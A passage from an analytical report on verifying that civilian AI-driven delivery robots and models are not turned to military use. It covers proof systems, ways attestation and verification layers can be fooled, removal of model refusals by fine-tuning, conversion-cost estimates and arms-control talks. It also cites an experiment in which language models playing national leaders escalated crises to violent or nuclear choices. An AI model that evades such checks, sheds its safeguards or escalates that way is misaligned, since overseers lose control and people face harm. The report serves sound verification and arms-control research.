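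|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 seconds |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single data-centre or workstation graphics processor. Proving an answer took 41 to 50 times as long as computing it with Sable, and about 72 times as long with FlashProve, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load. Ordinary processors are far slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving took almost nine minutes for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, with only 16 tokens of text.

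A moving robot cannot wait for any of these proofs. A delivery vehicle's geofence checks its position every tenth of a second, but at 5 metres per second the vehicle would travel more than 460 metres while Sable proved one answer. The port could still ask for proofs afterwards. If each of the fleet's 20,000 daily instructions filled a 1,024-token request, one processor running FlashProve would need about 52 hours to prove them all, so three processors could keep up. Proving 100 instructions chosen at random would take one processor about 16 minutes.

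*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a faster check with a weaker guarantee. The developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, then reveals those along a path through the network for the client to check. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4, which is fast enough for a robot. However, the client sees only a small part of the calculation, and the proof reveals the weights along the path.

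Exact proofs also require a change to the model. Rounding in an ordinary language model can vary with the hardware and with how many requests are processed together, so Sable and FlashProve use versions that calculate only with whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 and the original ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions in a test text. If the fleet's firm adopted such a version, the port would have to repeat its refusal tests, because a different first word can lead the model to comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

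Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. The fleet would produce that many in a day. FlashProve hides the weights and needs a new commitment only after about 16 million requests, or 800 days of the fleet's instructions. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by hiding the weights afresh in every proof.

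FlashProve has other gaps. By default, a proof covers only one token, and an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so "drive to bay six after the crane has left" could become "drive to bay six". The developers used Lean to prove the protocol sound, but Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

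A more basic problem is that these proofs verify individual answers and don't show which software is installed. Suppose someone retrains a vehicle's model to follow people but leaves its other answers unchanged. The firm could still produce a valid proof for every ordinary instruction by running the original model on a server. The two models' answers would differ only for an order to follow someone, and the owner could delete that order from the log.

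If the port's contract lets it copy the weights, it can run logged instructions through its own copy and needs no proof. Proofs are most useful to a verifier who isn't allowed to see the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

### What a correct report leaves open

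An attestation report can be entirely accurate even when the vehicle violates the firm's declaration. If version 4.2 already contained a hidden trigger when the auditor examined it, every vehicle with that trigger would still pass attestation, because its software would match the version examined.

The owner could also install another computer to drive the vehicle while the original keeps sending correct reports from a workshop. An inspector can look for this by sending a challenge on the spot and checking that the computer that answers is wired to the brakes and steering.

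Changing a vehicle's sensors can alter its behaviour without altering any file. If someone replaced an ordinary camera with a thermal one, the perception software might work badly at first, but its hash would stay the same. Moving a camera by a few centimetres could also make the software misjudge distances. Some sensors can identify themselves with their own keys, but a key does not show where the sensor is pointing or whether someone has put a filter over the lens.

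If the security chip is compromised, nothing it signs is reliable. Someone who extracts the signing key from one vehicle can forge clean reports for that vehicle indefinitely. If the firm had used the same key in all 400 vehicles to save money, the attacker could forge reports for the whole fleet.

Mittelsteadt proposes a check that does not depend on the vehicle's own reports. Computers emit faint radiation as they run, and a monitor attached to an inspected system could compare the system's emissions with those recorded during the inspection. An unusual pattern might indicate altered code. He says the idea needs more research. Driverless vehicles would be difficult to check this way because their computers do different work in rain, in traffic and when parked.

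### Why retraining works so easily

The depot with its radios switched off would only have to make a change, not hide it. Verified boot would make this harder, because the vehicle's computer would reject altered weights. However, the depot could replace the computer and run a copy of the weights on the new one.

A language model learns most of what it can do from a very large amount of text. Developers usually teach it afterwards to refuse certain requests, using far fewer examples. This second stage makes some answers less likely but leaves most of the model's abilities in place. A model that refuses to follow a man through a container yard still has information about what following is, where the yard is and what a man looks like.

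Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights in the same way whether the developer or a later owner does it. The procedure doesn't make refusals permanent, so training on new examples can undo refusals learned from earlier ones. The new examples don't have to concern the forbidden subject, and owners have weakened refusals by accident while training models for harmless work.

Adding a task is also easy, because a perception model that recognises forklifts and lorries already detects wheels, edges and moving objects. It needs far fewer images to learn a new type of vehicle than it did to learn its first. This saves the firm money when it adapts the fleet to a new port, and it would save an army money in the same way.

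### Models that resist

Some researchers are trying to train models so that removing their safeguards takes about as much work as training a new model. So far they have achieved much less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when outside testers attacked the best of these methods, the safeguards held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

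Many of these methods are forms of "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's original training data works better than adding protections after training. In a 2025 experiment that the *Singapore Consensus* cites, researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as models protected after training, though those later protections were weak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even if a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attack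 may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt, which requires no training.

Filtering training data suits subjects that few ordinary tasks require. A model can help run a port without having been trained on text about dangerous pathogens, but a delivery vehicle trained without examples of people could not avoid them. The firm could leave out pictures of tanks, but an army would then have to supply its own, and it probably has many. Filtering would not make the vehicle any less able to haul shells.

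Other researchers want models that perform well on an authorised task and learn other tasks poorly. This is difficult for the fleet because its authorised task is so close to the forbidden ones. A driving model that adapted badly to unfamiliar ground would be less useful to an army, but it would also perform poorly at the next port.

Developers have begun to test what a hostile user could make a model do by retraining it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that these versions did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability. *Open Technical Problems* found no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. OpenAI's test measured what the models could do after retraining, not whether they would still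 refuse, so it would not reassure a port worried about refusals. Attackers can also vary many details of the training, and a test covers only the combinations tried.

### The cost of conversion

A verifier can rarely confirm that a model cannot be converted, because anyone with the weights and enough effort can change it. The verifier can instead estimate how much data, skill, time and money someone would need to make the system do a forbidden task to a stated standard.

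To measure it, the port would hire engineers who had not worked for the firm, give them one vehicle and a budget, and ask them to convert the vehicle in a closed yard. The results might look like the following, where every figure is invented except the four months that the makers of the Leonidas truck reported taking to integrate its microwave device.

| Forbidden task | Data | Skill | Time | Money |
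|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul ammunition | None | A dispatcher | Minutes | None |
| Drive to coordinates without the language model | None | One vehicle engineer | 3 days | $2,000 |
| Follow a named person on request | Under 1,000 examples | One machine-learning engineer | 2 days | $5,000 |
| Recognise military vehicles | 5,000 labelled images | Two engineers | 6 weeks | $60,000 |
| Carry and aim a weapon | Results of test firings | A specialised company | 4 months | $3 million |

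The four columns should stay separate because a single score would hide that different buyers lack different things. An army has labelled images and money but may be short of time, while a small armed group may have time but no engineers.

The time column also shows which changes a monthly inspection would probably miss, such as one the owner reverses after two days. The port has to rely on frequent attestation to detect these changes, or accept that it may find out too late.

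Money depends on how many vehicles someone wants to convert. If *F* is the cost of working out the change once and *v* is the cost of applying it to each vehicle, converting *n* vehicles costs:

$$C(n) = F + nv$$

Suppose that retraining the language model costs $5,000 and installing it costs $50 per vehicle. Converting 20 vehicles then costs $6,000. If the model had been trained to resist retraining, and this made retraining ten times as expensive, the total would be $51,000. If verified boot instead forced the army to replace each vehicle's computer for $3,000, the total would be $65,000. Converting all 400 vehicles would cost $70,000 with the resistant model and about $1.2 million with verified boot, because an attacker can retrain the model once and copy it to every vehicle but has to replace the computer in each one.

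These costs matter only in comparison with the alternatives. With new computers, converting 20 vehicles costs $3,250 each, on top of their purchase price. That cost would be ample protection if an army could fit open driving software to an equally priced vehicle for $1,000, since nobody would bother converting the fleet. But if the alternative cost $50,000 per vehicle, converting the fleet would be much cheaper. The verifier should therefore report the price of the cheapest substitute next to the cost of conversion.

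A successful test sets an upper limit on the time and money needed to convert a vehicle. If two engineers did it in two days for $5,000, someone with inside knowledge might need only an afternoon. A failed test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one team did not succeed within one budget. The port should record it as "two engineers failed in 20 days with $40,000", without adding that the vehicle is secure.

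The entry on the ability to follow people might then read: "Version 4.2, tested in November 2026. Two engineers without inside knowledge, working from one vehicle and its public manual, made it follow a named person in 47 of 50 trials after spending two days and $5,000. They could not load altered weights on the original computer, so they replaced it." This entry shows what the team started with, what counted as success and which protection held. The port should repeat the test at least once a year, because better open models and cheaper computing will lower the cost of modification even if the vehicles stay the same. It should give the details of the method only to the firm and the licensing officer, since publishing them would also lower that cost.

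## Verification between rival states

The port authority can compare the delivery firm's claims with company registers, cargo records and other customers' reports. These sources are useful because the firm doesn't control them, but a government might control them all. If it wanted to give civilian vehicles to its army, it could order the port, the registry and the customs service to keep matching false records, so checking all three would provide no more evidence than checking one.

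Inspection can also threaten the state being inspected. An inspector who copies the weights of a vehicle's AI model to look for hidden triggers then has the whole model. If the inspector finds a flaw that would let an outsider stop the vehicles, the inspector's government may prefer to keep it secret for use in a war. Neither side will trust the other's equipment, because the host's meter might give false readings and the verifier's might contain a hidden recorder.

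### Detecting a conversion in time

To apply Paul Nitze's standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, a verifier has to estimate how many converted vehicles would matter and then check that

$$t_d + t_r \le t_c$$

where *t_d* is the longest time a conversion could go unnoticed, *t_r* is the time the other side needs to respond, and *t_c* is the time the conversion takes.

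Suppose a country's ports and warehouses use 40,000 of the delivery vehicles. A neighbouring state thinks 2,000 converted ones would threaten it, and it would need two months to strengthen its border. If fitting weapons takes four months and inspectors come every month, the neighbour has at least three months' warning, which is enough. But if retraining the language model to follow people takes two days, the neighbour could not strengthen its border in time even if it learned of the retraining as soon as it began. The vehicles could also haul ammunition without any conversion.

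More frequent inspections can't solve this problem, because the response alone takes longer than the conversion. The neighbour could prepare its response in advance, treating every delivery vehicle as a possible army lorry, but that is expensive and may look aggressive. It could also negotiate a limit on the number of vehicles near the border, such as 1,500 within 200 kilometres. The limit would keep the number nearby below the threatening level whatever their intended use, and satellites could help count them.

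Nitze's standard makes the verifier's job easier in one respect. The neighbour can miss one vehicle that an army unit borrowed for a weekend, as long as it notices 2,000 out of 40,000. Inspecting 59 vehicles at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. The port authority needs 55 inspections to detect the same share of its smaller fleet, 20 out of 400. The difficulty is getting a complete list of the rival's vehicles and permission to visit 59 randomly chosen places in its territory.

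### Telling two missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the two missiles looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

Calling the SS-20 and SS-25 "externally identical" goes too far. The SS-25 was longer and had three stages instead of two. The treaty addressed missiles with a stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned one. The SS-25 travelled in a closed canister that could have held an SS-20 instead. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the pattern of neutrons coming through the canister wall was different. The basic point of the precedent still holds, since inspectors determined which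 missile was inside without opening the canister.

The method worked because the two missiles differed physically in a way the host could not easily disguise. A neutron count also revealed little about how the warheads worked. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, stress that trained experts could independently check such measurements against objective standards.

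No measurement of the delivery vehicles' software has all these advantages. A hash reveals almost nothing about a program's design, but the port's copy and the army's would have the same hash. A refusal test could distinguish a retrained model from the original, but the army could reinstall the original before the inspectors arrived. Researchers might one day determine a model's purpose from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that such methods can't yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

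The closest equivalent may be weighing the cargo. Artillery shells weigh roughly ten times as much as the same volume of furniture, so a weighbridge and a camera at the port gate could distinguish the two without anyone opening a crate or reading code. Tiles and tinned food are heavy too, so a high reading would only be a reason to look inside. The measurement would also miss vehicles that never came back through the gate. The INF Treaty addressed a similar problem by letting American inspectors keep a permanent watch outside the factory that assembled the SS-25. A state could likewise station inspectors at the vehicle factory to count vehicles as they leave.

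### Six ways to watch large computing projects

Most detailed proposals for verifying agreements on AI start from computer chips, which inspectors can count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation RAND, covers projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared projects follow the rules and that no undeclared ones exist. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence.

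| Layer | What it requires | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips that keep a trustworthy record of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | A secure computer on which to re-run part of the declared work | Nobody has solved several of the technical problems |
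| Whistleblower programmes | Safe channels and incentives for staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Access to the people who did the work | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. They base this on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on a trial. They expect the first three layers to be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. For example, nobody has a proven way to confirm from the data flowing between a cluster's chips that the cluster did only the declared work. The last three layers need no new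 technology and could start much sooner.

The technical layers would help a verifier identify and test the models, data and code used in a large project, which could support an agreement limiting military models. But the layers would miss a conversion of the delivery vehicles, because retraining one language model takes far too little computing for a system designed for thousands of chips to detect.

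The staff-based layers are more useful for checking a purpose. A loader at an army depot can see what the vehicles carry, and an engineer may remember who asked to have the refusals removed. Converting 2,000 vehicles would involve many such people. If 200 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But people who work together don't decide independently, and a government can lower the chance by choosing loyal staff, frightening the others, and limiting how many people know. If only ten people knew, the chance would be under 10%.

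### Locating chips and limiting their connections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, sets three goals for verifiers: finding out where AI chips are, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and making sure that a model evaluation tests the right model.

Inspectors could start on the first goal by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A less intrusive method would have each chip reply to signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives four milliseconds after the signal left, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. However, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can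 have another device reply from the declared location. Even without cheating, the method would often be too imprecise for the delivery fleet, because a port and an army depot may be only a few kilometres apart.

For the second goal, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users in text requires sending very little. Inspectors could allow fast communication within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but would not have to see any code. This limit wouldn't prevent anyone from retraining the vehicles' language model, which would fit easily within one group of chips.

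The third goal depends on protected hardware and attestation. Scher and Thiergart warn that even with these, testers may be unable to measure the property that matters, because the science of evaluation is immature.

Most of the paper's methods need years of research. For governments that need to act sooner, it mainly suggests using physical access in place of the missing technology, which it considers often possible if the political will exists. That is plausible for large data centres, but more access to a vehicle would not show what its owner plans to do next month.

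One proposal that addresses purpose more directly is for rival states to agree on principles for their AI systems, such as refusing to help violate international agreements, and to train the systems to follow them. On a small scale, a delivery vehicle could be trained to refuse military tasks. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this approach was probably feasible for the systems of that time after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Each state would still have its systems' weights, though, so it could train them to stop refusing.

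### Guarantees built into hardware

Designers could build chips that block a retrained model from running, instead of asking a state not to retrain it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report the chip's past activity and enforce rules on its use.

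A government will worry that a rival has hidden a flaw in the device's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design it together and justify every choice, which would make a flaw harder to hide. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could build its own processor to the same specification. Every operation would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. A flaw planted in one processor would be of little use, although the two sides would still need a case for the device that both trusted.

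An international body would also have to watch production, register chip factories and track the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. This would give a 63% chance of catching at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 2% chance if there were 20. Random sampling is therefore better at protecting limits on large training projects than at keeping a few altered devices from reaching an army. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

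Aarne and Petrie also discuss using the guarantees to verify military "cyber-physical systems", in which software controls a physical machine. The same hardware could go into civilian drones or the delivery vehicles. The guarantee processor could then refuse to run any model missing from an agreed register, so an army could not use a retrained model on the original chip. Attestation would only report the change. But the army could fit another chip, which might be easy to find, since Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement could exempt consumer graphics chips. The army could also leave the approved model in place and use the vehicle to carry shells.

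Chip counts, network taps, power meters and connection limits address computing power. Hardware guarantees can also limit which models run. Inspection of selected subsystems and agreed principles for models address what a machine can or will do. Only people and intelligence agencies are likely to provide direct evidence of what a government wants the machine for.

### Whether to start before the methods are ready

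Fujimoto and Benz argue that current arms control can't handle military AI. They accept that earlier agreements reduced the danger of nuclear war, but point out that those agreements covered objects that governments had developed over decades and that inspectors could measure. Private companies now lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

They also think inspectors would have to predict a model's decisions, which nobody can do reliably. In a 2024 experiment they cite, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are old, but Fujimoto and Benz cite similar results from 12 later ones. If two states signed an agreement and then let such models advise them, neither could confirm that the other's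 model would comply with it.

Their closest comparison is with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system despite decades of negotiation. Biological research is mostly dual-use, many companies and governments take part in it, and the necessary skills have spread around the world. The same is true of AI, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. These points also apply to the delivery fleet, so the comparison is a stronger argument against verifying civilian robots than the experiments with simulated leaders are.

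Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control experts to develop better tools. One of their ideas is to limit computing power only in military projects, where they suspect it is more closely related to danger than in AI generally. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, but it looks doubtful for converted civilian vehicles, since the original developer has already done most of the computing.

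Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. All of these systems replaced weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

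Baker concludes that governments should build an incomplete system early, with legal powers that let them close its gaps quickly when they have the will. If they wait for a complete method, they may face a crisis with no trained inspectors, no legal authority and no experience of letting a rival inspect them. He also found that states had accepted intrusions as serious as those AI verification would require, such as when the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

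The absence of known major failures is less reassuring than it sounds, because undiscovered cheating can't appear in the record and Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems. If there were three, a system that misses 60% of violations would still have about a 6% chance of catching all three. Baker is also optimistic only about verifying the training of large models on specialised chips, and only if governments make substantial preparations.

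His argument for starting small still applies to the delivery fleet. Two rivals could begin by letting each other count and weigh civilian vehicles at a few ports, where neither has many secrets to lose. This would not meet Nitze's standard for software changes, but inspectors would learn how often honest operators have missing vehicles or unexplained trips. They need to know this to judge whether 30 missing vehicles in a month is unusual. Fujimoto and Benz are probably right that no current method could support a treaty that depends on what software is for, but that is a poor reason not to start collecting such evidence.

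### The United Nations talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 its expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be legally binding.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes lethal autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon's directive does, so it too leaves out an unarmed delivery vehicle that carries shells.

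The draft provides no inspections or other means for one state to check another. It directs states to review new weapons for legality and encourages them to share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. States must also have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Some of the draft's other measures, such as limiting a weapon to a defined area and ensuring someone can deactivate it in time, would be fairly easy to test, but the draft gives no outsider the right to do so.

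The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The following week, the chair summarised the agreed elements as a description of the weapons, the application of existing law, human judgement and control, risk reduction and accountability, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not mention verification between states. Austria complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

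The convention's review conference was to make the next decision in November. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on 29 October, and he took the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

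That majority was not enough under the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

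The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The conference's Swiss president defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will now have to pursue them in another forum. There they could proceed without Russian or American consent, but the resulting treaty might not bind the countries whose compliance its members most want to verify.

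### Measures that need no inspection

Rivals can reduce some risks without agreeing on limits or letting inspectors in, through what diplomats call confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed reductions, and note that researchers have already proposed them for military AI. One example is the voluntary exchange of legal-review practices in the United Nations draft. An older one is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules and signals for encounters between their warships at sea. Each navy could see for itself whether the other followed them.

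A government with a large robot fleet could publish how many vehicles it has and where they normally work. It could promise to notify its neighbours before the army borrows more than, say, 100 of them, give each vehicle a visible number and a radio beacon, and keep a telephone line open for questions. If 300 vehicles then moved towards the border because of a flood, the neighbour would have an explanation before its satellites noticed them. The neighbour could check that explanation against the weather, the route and the number of vehicles that went home afterwards.

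A direct line would also help after an accident. Fujimoto and Benz cite the concern that if a military AI system caused an incident that looked like an attack, the government responsible would struggle to convince its rival that it was a mistake. Unexplained software failures make this harder because neither side can promise they won't happen again. The government could at least withdraw the vehicles at once and let the other side watch.

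None of these measures would stop a government that had decided to lie. It could send accurate notices for years and then use a false one to cover an attack. The neighbour should therefore treat a notice as an explanation to check, and stay ready to respond as quickly as it would without one. A missing notice may be more informative. If a government has always announced movements of more than 100 vehicles and 300 appear near the border unannounced, the neighbour has reason to ask about them that day.
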